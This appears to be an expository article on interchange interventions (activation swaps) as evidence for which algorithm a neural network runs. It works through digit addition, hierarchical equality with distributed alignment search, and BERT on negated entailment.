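# Interchange interventions as evidence for which algorithm a neural network runs

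## Why the same answers can come from different algorithms, and how an activation swap tests them

An interchange intervention, or activation swap, tests which algorithm a neural network uses to reach its answers. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and lets the computation finish. Any specific account of the algorithm implies what the network should answer after the swap, and the experimenter compares that with the actual answer. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe the inner workings of trained models as algorithms a person can follow.

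Activation swaps are needed because one function can usually be computed by many algorithms. For example, to sum three digits, you can add the first two and then the third, add the last two and then the first, or keep the first digit in memory and add the others to it at the end. All three procedures give 6 for the digits 1, 2 and 3, and they agree on the other 999 inputs as well, so even a full list of the answers can't show which one produced them. When a task has too many inputs to list, longer testing can rule out algorithms that give wrong answers on some inputs, but it can't distinguish between algorithms that give the same output for every input. Such algorithms are *behaviorally equivalent*.

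### Levels of description, and theories that mimic each other

Cognitive scientists faced this problem with people long before it arose for neural networks. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed that a full account of an information-processing system needs three kinds of analysis. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) describes the computational level as specifying what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute in its environment. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system encodes information and the steps that transform it. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as neurons, that carry out those steps. Marr's own example was an adding machine. The computational level covers the fact that it adds numbers, and the algorithmic level covers whether it uses Arabic,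 Roman or binary numerals. Input-output data are direct evidence that the machine adds, but much weaker evidence of which numerals it uses.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist who held that thinking is literally computation, called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also run the same program. According to a post in a University of Southampton discussion archive, strong equivalence requires the internal states to match at the level of the software, but the hardware can be anything.

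A dispute over mental images showed how hard it is to get from weak to strong equivalence. Some psychologists thought that people store a remembered scene in a picture-like form, and others thought they store it as a set of statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior could not settle the matter. For example, suppose the picture theory explains some task by an operation that rotates the stored picture. A defender of statements can then posit an operation that converts the statements into the picture-like code, rotates that, and converts the result back. If each code can be converted into the other without loss, the two theories predict the same responses.

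Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions, and listed the assumption of an invertible function between the two theories' states as one of five fallacies in the argument. His objection is reasonable for people, because psychologists can also measure response times and errors, which can differ between theories that agree on everything else. A standard feedforward network provides less evidence, because it performs the same number of operations on every input, so its speed doesn't reveal which algorithm it runs.

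When different algorithms would give the same answers, researchers can look inside the system for evidence of which one it runs. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical essay on weak and strong equivalence, concludes that nobody should study the mind's procedures apart from the brain processes that carry them out. Studying those processes is slow, and the results are incomplete. Artificial networks are much easier to study because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and set every internal quantity of a deep learning model exactly.

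### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A neural network is a long arithmetic expression arranged in layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, usually applies a simple function such as turning negative results into zero, and passes the result on. A unit's result for a particular input is its *activation*. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Nobody programs the intermediate steps, and inspecting the weights seldom reveals them.

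An experimenter can compare a network with an algorithm because both are *causal models*. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a rule for each that computes its value from the others. An *intervention* sets one or more variables to fixed values, overriding their rules, and leaves all the other rules unchanged. In the network, every unit is a variable and the weights determine the rules. An algorithm is a much smaller causal model, with input variables, an output variable, and *intermediate variables* for the quantities it computes along the way.

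The three ways of adding digits x, y and z differ in their intermediate variable:

- Left-first computes S = x + y, and then the output S + z.
- Right-first computes T = y + z, and then the output x + T.
- x-only stores V = x, and then computes the output V + y + z.

### The swap, worked by hand

To perform an interchange intervention on an algorithm A, we run it on one input, the *source* s, and record the value of a chosen intermediate variable V. We then run A on another input, the *base* b, with V set to the recorded value. The result is called a *counterfactual output*, written A(b; V←s).

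Let the base be (x, y, z) and the source (x′, y′, z′). Under left-first, the swap brings in x′ + y′, and z still comes from the base. Under right-first, it brings in y′ + z′, and x still comes from the base. The table gives the results for the base (1, 2, 3) and two sources.

| Algorithm | Swapped variable | Output after the swap | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-first | x + y | x′ + y′ + z | 12 | 12 |
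| Right-first | y + z | x + y′ + z′ | 15 | 12 |
| x-only | x | x′ + y + z | 9 | 9 |

Without a swap, all three algorithms give 6 for the base. With the source (4, 5, 9), they give three different outputs, so if a network runs one of the three, a single experiment would show which one. With the source (4, 5, 6), the left-first and right-first algorithms both give 12, so an output of 12 would be consistent with either.

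The condition for that tie follows from setting the two formulas equal:

x′ + y′ + z = x + y′ + z′

The y′ cancels, which leaves x′ − x = z′ − z, so left-first and right-first tie exactly when x and z change by the same amount from base to source. From (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6), both go up by 3, so the two algorithms tie. From (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 9), x goes up by 3 and z by 6, so they don't. A base and a source form a *separating pair* for two behaviorally equivalent algorithms if the algorithms give different counterfactual outputs on them. A pair can separate some algorithms but not others. For example, (1, 2, 3) with (4, 5, 6) doesn't separate left-first from right-first, but it separates both from x-only. Left-first and x-only tie only when y′ = y.

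Geiger and colleagues (2021) explain a swap using the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). The example illustrates a swap well, but it doesn't show the order of the additions. A later explainer from the Stanford AI Lab uses the base (1, 3, 5) with the same source, where adding left-first gives 14 and adding right-first would give 12.

Ties of this sort are rare if the experimenter draws inputs at random. Two digits can differ by d in 10 − |d| ways, so the number of ways for x and z to change by the same amount is the sum of (10 − |d|)² over all d from −9 to 9. That is 670 out of 10,000, or 6.7%. But many tasks have only two possible answers, such as true and false. In those tasks, two rival algorithms will often agree on about half of all random swaps by coincidence, so the choice of input pairs matters a great deal.

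### Carrying the swap over to a network

On the network's side the operation is the same, except that nobody knows in advance where the variable is. The experimenter picks a *site*, some part of the activations such as a set of units, and proposes that this site carries the variable. The proposal is an *alignment*. Write N(b; L←s) for the output of network N on base b when the activations at site L take the values they have on source s. The prediction to test is then

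N(b; L←s) = A(b; V←s)

for every base b and every source s. The experimenter does not need to know how the site encodes the variable. Whatever activations the source input produces there, they stand for whatever value the algorithm's variable has on that source.

This way of reading activations can fail, and if it does, the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose a site carries x + y, but we hypothesize that it carries x. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activations at the site, yet x is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. No consistent rule can read x from those activations, so some swap will produce an output that differs from the one the hypothesis predicts.

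In an appendix, Geiger and colleagues (2021) construct a small network that runs left-first by design. It has three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 both have activation x + y, and unit 2 has activation z. The output is the sum of units 1 and 2, with a weight of zero on unit 3. Take the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9). Swapping unit 1's activation from the source into the base gives 9 + 3 = 12, the left-first output. Swapping unit 3's gives 6, the same output as the base without a swap, because the output doesn't depend on unit 3.

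Swapping unit 2, which carries only z, also gives 3 + 9 = 12. In both inputs the first two digits happen to add up to the third, so the pair that separated the three algorithms can't show whether unit 1 or unit 2 carries x + y. The source (4, 5, 6) can't show the order of the additions, but it does separate the two units, because swapping unit 1 gives 12 and swapping unit 2 gives 9. No single pair can make all these distinctions, so a serious test runs thousands of pairs.

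*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) summarizes such a test:

IIA = (pairs for which N(b; L←s) equals A(b; V←s)) ÷ (all pairs tried)

If the base and source inputs are the same in every pair, the swap changes nothing, and IIA equals ordinary accuracy, which is how often the network agrees with the algorithm without a swap. IIA is a stricter standard when the inputs differ. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can have perfect accuracy on a task but imperfect IIA for a given algorithm, which means it gets the answers in some other way.

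The hand-built network has a thousand inputs, and so a million ordered pairs, and its IIA can be calculated by hand. At unit 1, left-first has an IIA of 100%. Right-first has 6.7% because of the ties above, and x-only has 10% because of the pairs in which y = y′. At unit 3, where a swap has no effect, left-first still scores 6.7%, because x′ + y′ sometimes equals x + y and the algorithm then implies no change.

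Restricting the pairs to sources like (4, 5, 6), in which every digit exceeds the base's by the same amount, raises right-first's IIA at unit 1 from 6.7% to 100%, although the network has not changed. An IIA score applies only to the pairs tested, and its value as evidence depends on how many of those pairs distinguish the algorithm from its plausible rivals.

Geiger and colleagues (2021) took two such precautions when they studied a real language model. First, they emphasized what they called impactful pairs, where the algorithm implies that the swap changes the answer, because a site with no effect on the output passes every other pair. Second, they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap succeeds in both directions, instead of relying on an average success rate. Within that set, the algorithm describes the network without exception for the variable under test. An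 average can be high even if no sizable set of this kind exists.

The exact relation that IIA approximates is *causal abstraction*. In the definition of Geiger and colleagues (2023), an alignment divides the network's units into groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a remainder that stands for nothing. A function τ translates the activations of the groups into values of the variables, and a function ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under that alignment if

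τ(state of N under intervention i) = state of A under intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. The interventions include swaps of several variables at once from different sources, so left-first has to get the combination of S from one source and z from another right too.

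The algorithm can have far fewer connections than the network. In a densely connected network, every unit is connected to every input, and the activation at the site for x + y may well correlate with z. This correlation does not count against left-first as long as the information about z at that site does not affect the output.

In a real model, the hard part is finding the site. The Stanford AI Lab calls the set of possible alignments astronomically large, since any group of units in any layer could be the right one. Researchers first narrowed the search with heuristics, and later methods learn the site by gradient descent. These later methods call for caution, because an alignment of unlimited flexibility can provably match any network to any algorithm.

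### Information that is present but unused

*Probing* is an older way to find out what a network represents. A researcher trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict some quantity from the activations at a site. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but probing can't show whether the network uses it. In the hand-built network, a probe would predict x + y equally well from unit 1 and from unit 3, though only unit 1 contributes to the output.

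Geiger and colleagues (2021) give a second network that also adds three digits without error. Its hidden units have the activations x + y, x + y + z, and z, and the output copies the middle one. A probe reads x + y perfectly off the first unit and z off the third, so someone relying on probes would find every variable of the left-first algorithm and probably stop there. But swapping the first unit's activation from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) leaves the output at 6, where left-first implies 12. This network adds all three digits in a single step, and the partial sum is a by-product.

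The same contrast appears in a larger network, BERT, a language model that researchers had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They looked for where BERT represents the relation between the two sentences' object nouns, including any adjectives, such as "odd idea" and "idea". Probes trained on 12,800 examples found the relation at nearly every location tested, and subtracting each probe's score on a control task with random labels did not change this result. Swaps found only a few locations where the relation affected the verdict as it should. The probes correctly detected the information in all those places, but they would have been a poor guide to how BERT reached its verdicts.

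Attribution methods do measure causal influence, but they give each unit only a single number for how much it contributed. Suppose a network adds four digits by way of two partial sums. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both partial sums are 7, and *integrated gradients*, a standard attribution method, assigns 7 to each, so its scores don't distinguish the two units. An activation swap does. Replacing the first partial sum with its value on (1, 1, 5, 2) lowers the output from 14 to 9, while replacing the second leaves the output unchanged.

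### Two limits that follow from the definition

Some swaps give the same result under every algorithm. Let h(b) be the activations of an entire layer on input b, and suppose the rest of the network computes its output from that layer alone, as a function g. The network's ordinary answer to b is then g(h(b)). Replacing the whole layer with its activations on the source input s changes the output to g(h(s)), which is the network's ordinary answer to s. The same happens in the algorithms. If the experimenter replaces every quantity that the final rule depends on, left-first, right-first and x-only all give 4 + 5 + 9 = 18 for the source (4, 5, 9).

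A swap can accidentally replace everything that determines the answer if the site is too large or too late in the network. For example, swapping the middle unit of the single-step network above always returns the source's sum. Similarly, the BERT classifier computes its verdict from one position in its final layer, so a swap there returns the verdict on the source whatever happened in the earlier layers. A hypothesis with a single intermediate variable that fixes the answer by itself would score 100% at such a site, but that score would not be evidence for the hypothesis. A swap can test which algorithm the network runs only if part of what determines the answer comes from the base.

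The other limit concerns the form in which a network stores a variable. Take left-first and replace S with U = r(S), where r is any one-to-one function. Change the last rule to match, so that the output is r⁻¹(U) + z. After a swap the new algorithm gives

r⁻¹(r(x′ + y′)) + z = x′ + y′ + z

which is the left-first result for every base and source. Let r(S) be 18 − S, for instance. The source (4, 5, 9) gives U = 9, the base (1, 2, 3) would have given U = 15, and after the swap the output is 18 − 9 + 3 = 12, as before. The same holds if U is S doubled, or S in Roman numerals. Geiger and colleagues (2023) treat such recodings under the name of bijective translation, and regard a model and its translation as two equivalent descriptions of one causal setup.

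This is Anderson's construction applied to a single variable inside the system. Swaps therefore leave open which numerals the adding machine uses, a question Marr assigned to the algorithmic level. In Pylyshyn's terms, swaps test for more than weak equivalence but less than a full match of programs.

Swaps can still distinguish algorithms whose variables group the inputs differently or affect different later steps. For example, no recoding turns left-first into right-first. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 5) have the same x + y but different values of y + z, so y + z can't be computed from x + y alone.

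A swap that supports one grouping doesn't show that the network computes the grouped sum as a separate step, because the experimenter sees only the output. Suppose a network stores x and y side by side at one site and adds them to z at the very end. Swapping the whole site gives x′ + y′ + z, the left-first result, for every pair of inputs. By the formal definition, left-first is a correct abstraction of this network, since each stored pair can be translated into its sum without error, but the network never computes that sum. To find that out, the experimenter has to split the site and swap only the part that holds x. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), this gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the site held only the sum, no swap within it could reliably produce x′ + y + z across inputs. Failure to find such a part is weaker evidence that the site holds only the sum, because the part may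 exist in a direction of the activations that nobody tried.

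## Hierarchical equality: does a network compare pairs or store objects?

The hand-built adding networks have known algorithms because someone wrote those algorithms into the weights. Training leaves no such record. To try activation swaps on a trained network, it helps to choose a task with a short list of plausible algorithms, and *hierarchical equality* is one. The input consists of four objects w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is

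(w = x) = (y = z)

The answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does, and False if exactly one pair matches. With letters for objects, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, A, B, C) and (A, B, C, C) are False.

### A task from the study of animals and children

Psychologists took up this task because solving it requires comparing two relations, whatever the objects are. In 1983 David Premack suggested that solving it might require a form of symbolic abstraction that only language makes possible. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) reviews the mixed evidence since then. In a 1997 study, chimpanzees solved a hierarchical task only if they had first been trained on simple same-or-different judgments. Crows have shown a similar transfer. Preschool children struggle with a seemingly similar matching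 problem, yet infants succeed at some relational matching tasks.

Different algorithms can give the same answers, so correct answers alone don't show which algorithm produced them. This undermines one view in this literature, that any creature that succeeds at an equality task must have something like a symbol for "same" in its mind. The problem applies to animals and children as much as to machines.

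Some researchers had concluded that standard neural networks could not learn equality in a way that extended to objects absent from training. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues traced the failures to the way earlier experiments encoded the objects. If each object has its own input unit, the units for new objects are always zero during training, so their weights never change and the network's answers about new objects are arbitrary. Representing objects as random vectors avoids this problem because every object uses every unit. Networks trained on random vectors learned hierarchical equality and gave correct answers about new objects. A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples, and a network with two needed a little over 20,000. The researchers had added the second layer because they suspected that one was too few to judge each pair and then compare the judgments. The faster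 learning fits that suspicion, but learning speed is only indirect evidence of which algorithm the network runs.

### Three algorithms with the same answers

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, looked for the algorithm inside a trained network. The network has three layers of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Its input is four random vectors, one per object, joined into a list of 16 or 32 numbers, and each layer has the same number of units as the input has numbers. Nothing in this design separates the first pair of objects from the second. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network correctly answered every training example and every test example, though the test vectors were new.

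Success on new objects rules out a memorized list of answers. It doesn't distinguish between these three algorithms, which are correct for any objects:

- Both-relations computes L = (w = x) and R = (y = z), and then the output L = R.
- Left-relation computes only L = (w = x), and then the output L = (y = z) in one step.
- First-object stores F = w, and leaves the whole comparison to the last step.

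Both-relations is the algorithm that cognitive scientists usually assume, and the other two serve as its rivals.

The base (A, A, B, B) and the source (C, C, D, E) form a separating pair because left-relation and first-object predict different outputs after the swap. Under left-relation, the swap brings in the source's value of L, which is True because C = C. The base's second pair also matches, so the output stays True. Under first-object, the swap brings in C, and the network should now compare C with A. That pair no longer matches but the second pair still does, so the output changes to False.

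For the base (A, A, B, C) and the source (D, E, F, F), the base's answer without a swap is False. Under left-relation, the swap sets L to False, and since the base's second pair doesn't match either, the output becomes True. Under first-object, the swap replaces the first A with D, which doesn't match the remaining A, so the output also becomes True. The pair is impactful in the sense of the earlier section because the swap changes the answer, but it can't distinguish the two algorithms because both give True.

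These examples follow a simple rule when the base and source share no objects. Under first-object, the swap puts a source object in the first position, where it can't match the base's second object, so the left pair is always a mismatch. Under left-relation, the left pair has whatever relation the source's left pair has.

| Base's left pair | Source's left pair | Left pair after the swap, left-relation | Left pair after the swap, first-object | Separating? |
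|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | match | mismatch | yes |
| match | mismatch | mismatch | mismatch | no |
| mismatch | match | match | mismatch | yes |
| mismatch | mismatch | mismatch | mismatch | no |

The two algorithms predict different outputs exactly when the source's first two objects match. If the four rows are equally common, a network that runs left-relation will agree with first-object on half of all swaps. A site that doesn't affect the output will agree with each algorithm half the time. An IIA near 0.5 on this task can therefore come from either a wrong hypothesis or a site that doesn't affect the output.

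### Why swapping neurons one by one fell short

A ReLU network can run both-relations with a separate set of neurons for each relation. Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a programming tutorial, gives the weights for objects made of two numbers each. In the first layer, four units hold the positive and negative parts of w − x, and four hold those of y − z. The sum of the first four is the total difference between w and x, which we can write as d, and the sum of the last four is the total difference e between y and z. The later layers compute the score

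|d − e| − 0.999999 (d + e)

and the network answers False if the score is above zero. With d = 0 and e = 5, the score is 5 − 4.999995, slightly above zero, so the answer is False, as it should be when one pair matches. If we swap in the first four units from a source with d = 3, the score is 2 − 7.999992, and the answer changes to True. The tutorial ran 2,048 such swaps on one or both groups of units, and the network's outputs matched the algorithm's.

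Training has no reason to keep the relations on separate neurons like this. It may spread each one over many neurons, and a single neuron may carry part of both. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a tiny network for the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂
h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

and it answers True if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. The network gets all four inputs right.

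The obvious algorithm for AND stores the first input as V₁ and the second as V₂, and combines them. Suppose h₁ carries V₁. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm takes V₁ = 1 from the source and V₂ = 1 from the base, so its counterfactual output is True. In the network, h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94. They add up to 1.54, and the network outputs False.

That is the only failure among the 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so the IIA is 15/16, or 94%. By the exact standard of causal abstraction, one failure is enough to reject the alignment. But the algorithm is a perfect description of the network once we look along different axes. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives

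y₁ = 0.94 h₁ + 0.34 h₂ = x₁
y₂ = −0.34 h₁ + 0.94 h₂ = x₂

If we swap only y₁, the rotated state for the same base and source is (1, 1). Rotating it forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network answers True. All 16 swaps now succeed. The neuron-by-neuron test failed because the experimenter chose neurons as the axes, though nothing in the network's computation favored them.

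### Distributed alignment search

In the AND network we could read the correct rotation off the weights. In a trained network nobody knows it, and *distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns it by gradient descent. The experimenter first chooses a layer and the number of dimensions, k, that each variable will occupy. For a single variable V, each training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the base b and the source s, and record the layer's activations, h(b) and h(s).
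2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R, which expresses the same activations along new axes.
3. In the rotated base, replace the first k coordinates with those of the rotated source.
4. Multiply by the inverse of R to return to the network's own neurons, and let the remaining layers compute an answer.
5. Compare that answer with the algorithm's counterfactual output A(b; V←s), and adjust R to reduce the error.

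Both-relations has two variables, so it uses two sources and two separate sets of k coordinates. Some of its training examples swap one relation and others swap both.

Gradient descent changes only R, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. R is an *orthogonal* matrix, meaning that it preserves all lengths and angles, so training can change which directions in the layer are swapped but can't stretch or bend the activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues note that any invertible, differentiable function could replace R in principle, but they left such functions to later work.

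The alternative was to test sets of neurons one at a time. Testing 32 candidate sets took 31 seconds, compared with about 500 seconds for DAS. But there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, so testing them all at that speed would take about 19 years.

With DAS, R could learn the algorithm's outputs instead of finding a variable in the network. Each rotation was trained on 640,000 swaps. The reported IIA is measured on those same swaps and is the best from three random starting points, which favors high scores. Memorization is a smaller worry here, because a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable numbers and a rotation of 32 has 496.

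### What the scores were

The table gives the IIA in the first layer for all three algorithms, and in the later layers for both-relations. The last column is from a test, described below, that splits the left relation. The bottom two rows use unrotated neurons.

| Neurons in layer | Dimensions per variable | Both-relations, layer 1 | Both-relations, layer 2 | Both-relations, layer 3 | Left-relation, layer 1 | First-object, layer 1 | First object inside left relation, layer 1 |
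|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Brute-force search | | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 | – |
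| Closest neuron-aligned match | | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | – |

Both-relations reaches 1.00 in layer 1, while first-object stays within a few points of 0.5 in every layer. Since half of the swaps separate left-relation from first-object, this is strong evidence that the first layer encodes whether w and x match in a form that later layers use. First-object's low score suggests that no rotation isolates w on its own, though gradient descent may have missed one.

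The neuron-aligned rows show how much the choice of axes matters. The brute-force search, which tried blocks of adjacent neurons, got 0.60. The other baseline, which swaps the neuron closest to each axis of the learned rotation, got 0.73. This is still far below 1.00, but it shows that the brute-force search missed at least one better set of neurons. Neither number is an upper limit on what neuron swaps could achieve.

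By the third layer the scores for both relation-based algorithms are at chance. It would be easy to conclude that the network has discarded the relations by then, but part of the drop follows from the architecture. The network's answer depends on the third layer through one linear score: it answers True if the score is positive. A rotation splits the layer's activations into two parts that add up to the whole, so after a swap the score is a sum f(s) + g(b), where f depends only on the source and g only on the base. For left-relation to be right about every combination of source and base, all of these would have to hold:

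f(match) + g(match) > 0
f(mismatch) + g(mismatch) > 0
f(match) + g(mismatch) < 0
f(mismatch) + g(match) < 0

Here the source's label refers to its left pair and the base's label to its right pair. Adding the first two lines gives a positive total, and adding the last two gives the same total but makes it negative. This is impossible, so at least one of the four combinations must fail. If the four are equally common, no rotation of the third layer can give left-relation an IIA above 75%, whatever the network has learned.

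The measured 0.50 is even lower, possibly because the third layer holds little besides the answer. In balanced data, the source input's answer is unrelated to whether its left pair matches, so transferring that answer produces agreement only at chance.

There is no such limit in the second layer, because another ReLU layer follows it. The low scores there, from 0.51 to 0.67, come from the trained network, in which DAS found no rotation that cleanly isolated the relations after the first layer. The information could still be present. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit for this task that stores the left relation and the final answer. The right relation holds exactly when those two are equal, so recovering it takes a comparison, which no rotation can do. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and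 colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that non-linear alignment maps remove the drop in deeper layers, a result with troubling implications that come up again with untrained networks.

### Splitting the variable that DAS found

Even if the IIA for left-relation is high, the site might store w and x separately, and the network might compare them only later, as described at the end of the previous section.

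To test this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues froze the rotation that had found the left relation and trained a second rotation inside the subspace it had picked out. They trained the second rotation on the counterfactual outputs of first-object, to find a half of that subspace that carries the first object. If the site held two separate objects, some half of it would hold w, and replacing that half with its value from the source (C, C, D, E) would change the output for (A, A, B, B) from True to False.

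The test found no such half, with an IIA between 0.50 and 0.51 at every size. The researchers concluded that the network encodes an abstract relation of equality and doesn't merely store the objects. The same test on a BERT model gave the opposite result for a variable that looked like word entailment, so the test can find stored items when they are present.

The conclusion goes slightly further than the test, because a network can store something between two objects and one true-or-false value. Geiger's hand-built network stores the difference w − x. That site passes every left-relation swap and contains no copy of w. Suppose the second rotation swaps the units for half of the coordinates there. If the left pairs in both the base and the source match, every difference is zero, so the swap changes nothing and the left pair still counts as a match. In the other three rows of the earlier table,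 some nonzero difference remains after the swap, so the pair counts as a mismatch, as first-object implies. The score would be 75%.

The reported 0.51 is well below that, which is some evidence that the network doesn't store a plain difference, at least if the later layers treat any remaining difference as a mismatch. This evidence is weaker than a positive result would be because it assumes that gradient descent found the best available rotation.

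It also covers only rotations. In Sutter and colleagues' rerun, first-object stayed around 50% even with their non-linear maps. After more experiments, they attributed this to the limited capacity of those maps, because the identity of the first object does seem to be encoded in the hidden layers. So the network probably retains information about w somewhere. The swaps support only the narrower claim that the part of the first layer that controls the left relation doesn't divide, along any direction DAS tried, into a part for w and a part for x.

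### Could DAS have manufactured the result?

Because DAS searches for directions that produce the algorithm's outputs, a high score might reflect the search more than the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues checked this by running DAS on networks with random weights, whose accuracy on hierarchical equality is 50%, the chance rate. They kept the input at 16 numbers and varied the number of hidden neurons.

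In small networks DAS couldn't raise the IIA. As the researchers had expected, the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, even though the network had learned nothing. Each extra neuron in a random network computes another arbitrary function of the input, which gives the rotation more functions to combine. The number of adjustable values in the rotation grows roughly with the square of the width, from 120 for 16 neurons to about 1.3 million for 1,600.

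They describe the control as a check that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviors from random structure. That is fair for the results in the table, because the trained networks had 16 or 32 neurons per layer, close to the size of the input. In wide networks, the same experiment suggests that part of a high score could come from the search for an alignment. A study of a wide model therefore needs a control with the same width and the same kind of alignment map. Sutter and colleagues got above 80% on untrained networks for this task by replacing the rotation with a flexible non-linear map.

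### Nested algorithms that both pass

Left-relation scored up to 0.99 in layer 1, the same as both-relations in the widest setting. These two hypotheses don't compete in the way that left-relation and first-object do, so their equal scores are not a failure to decide between them.

Let L(s) be the source's left relation and R(b) the base's right relation. Under both-relations, swapping L gives the output L(s) = R(b). Left-relation gives the same output, because its last step computes the right relation from the base's y and z, so no base-source pair can separate the two algorithms with this swap. Left-relation is both-relations with one variable folded into the last step. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe this kind of abstraction as ignoring some distinctions in a causally consistent way. If both-relations is a correct abstraction of a network, left-relation must be too, because its claims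 are a subset of those in both-relations.

Algorithms related like this are *nested*. One might hope that the finer algorithm at least makes extra claims that could fail, since it also covers swaps of R alone and of L and R together. With a single layer of activations, however, even these follow from the coarser one. Suppose that left-relation passes every swap at some subspace, and call the coordinates in that subspace u and all the remaining coordinates v. Now treat v as the site for the right relation. Swapping v from the source into the base produces the state

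(u from b, v from s)

We get the same state by using s as the base, b as the source, and swapping u. Left-relation passes every swap, so the network outputs whether L(b) = R(s), which is also the both-relations output for a swap of R. The same argument works when u and v come from two different sources. So a perfect score for left-relation guarantees a perfect score for both-relations, as long as the right relation may occupy the rest of the layer.

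In the table row with 16 neurons and 8 dimensions per variable, both-relations scored 1.00 and left-relation only 0.90. Because the algorithms are nested, the rotation behind the 1.00 must already have contained a subspace that handles swaps of L almost perfectly. If both scores come from the same trained network, left-relation could also have scored close to 1.00, and the ten-point gap comes entirely from the search for a rotation. The researchers say that the rotation's starting point matters, which is why they ran three and kept the best.

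The guarantee also makes a perfect both-relations score weaker evidence about the right pair. If v is the whole remainder of the layer, it could contain y and z as raw objects and still pass. The second rotation doesn't exclude this, because it only examined the left relation. The rows with small sites are more informative. With two dimensions for each relation, both-relations scored 0.97 in the 16-neuron network, and two numbers leave little room for two objects of four numbers each. This indirectly suggests that the first layer also condenses the right pair into something close to a relation.

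Geiger, Wu and colleagues advise that when IIA is below 100%, ranking algorithms by IIA indicates which one better approximates the network. This works for left-relation and first-object, because they predict different outputs for half of all swaps. It doesn't work for nested algorithms, whose ranking depends on the size of the site and on chance in the search.

The both-relations algorithm can be divided into finer steps. In Geiger's hand-built network, separate units represent the first and second coordinates of w − x. Swapping only the first coordinate's units tests an algorithm that checks whether the first numbers of w and x match, checks whether the second numbers match, and reports a match for the pair only if both do. This algorithm passes all its swaps, as do both-relations and left-relation. All three are true of the network and differ only in how many of its steps they include.

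## Word entailment and negation in BERT

The splitting test found no separate objects inside the equality network's left relation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues got the opposite result when they ran the same test on BERT. The task was *natural language inference*, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true.

### A dataset in which "not" reverses the answer

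Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the MoNLI dataset in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They took sentences from an existing collection and replaced a noun in each with more general or more specific nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For example, replacing "plants" with "flowers" in "The three children are not holding plants" gives a second sentence, and the two sentences form two examples, one in each order. The plants sentence entails the flowers sentence, because children who hold no plants hold no flowers. The reverse order is labeled "neutral", because children who hold no flowers may still hold another plant. Deleting "not" from both sentences switches the labels. MoNLI has 2,678 examples, of which 1,202 contain "not".

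BERT trained only on the original collection correctly labeled 94.4% of the examples without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was reliably answering as if "not" were absent. The gap is probably due to the collection having only 38 examples with negation in both sentences. After more training on negated examples, BERT scored 90.0% on negated sentences whose nouns it had not seen in negated sentences during training. A network that had memorized a label for each pair of nouns would have failed this test. But networks running several different algorithms could pass it, so the researchers considered it weak evidence about the network's internal computation.

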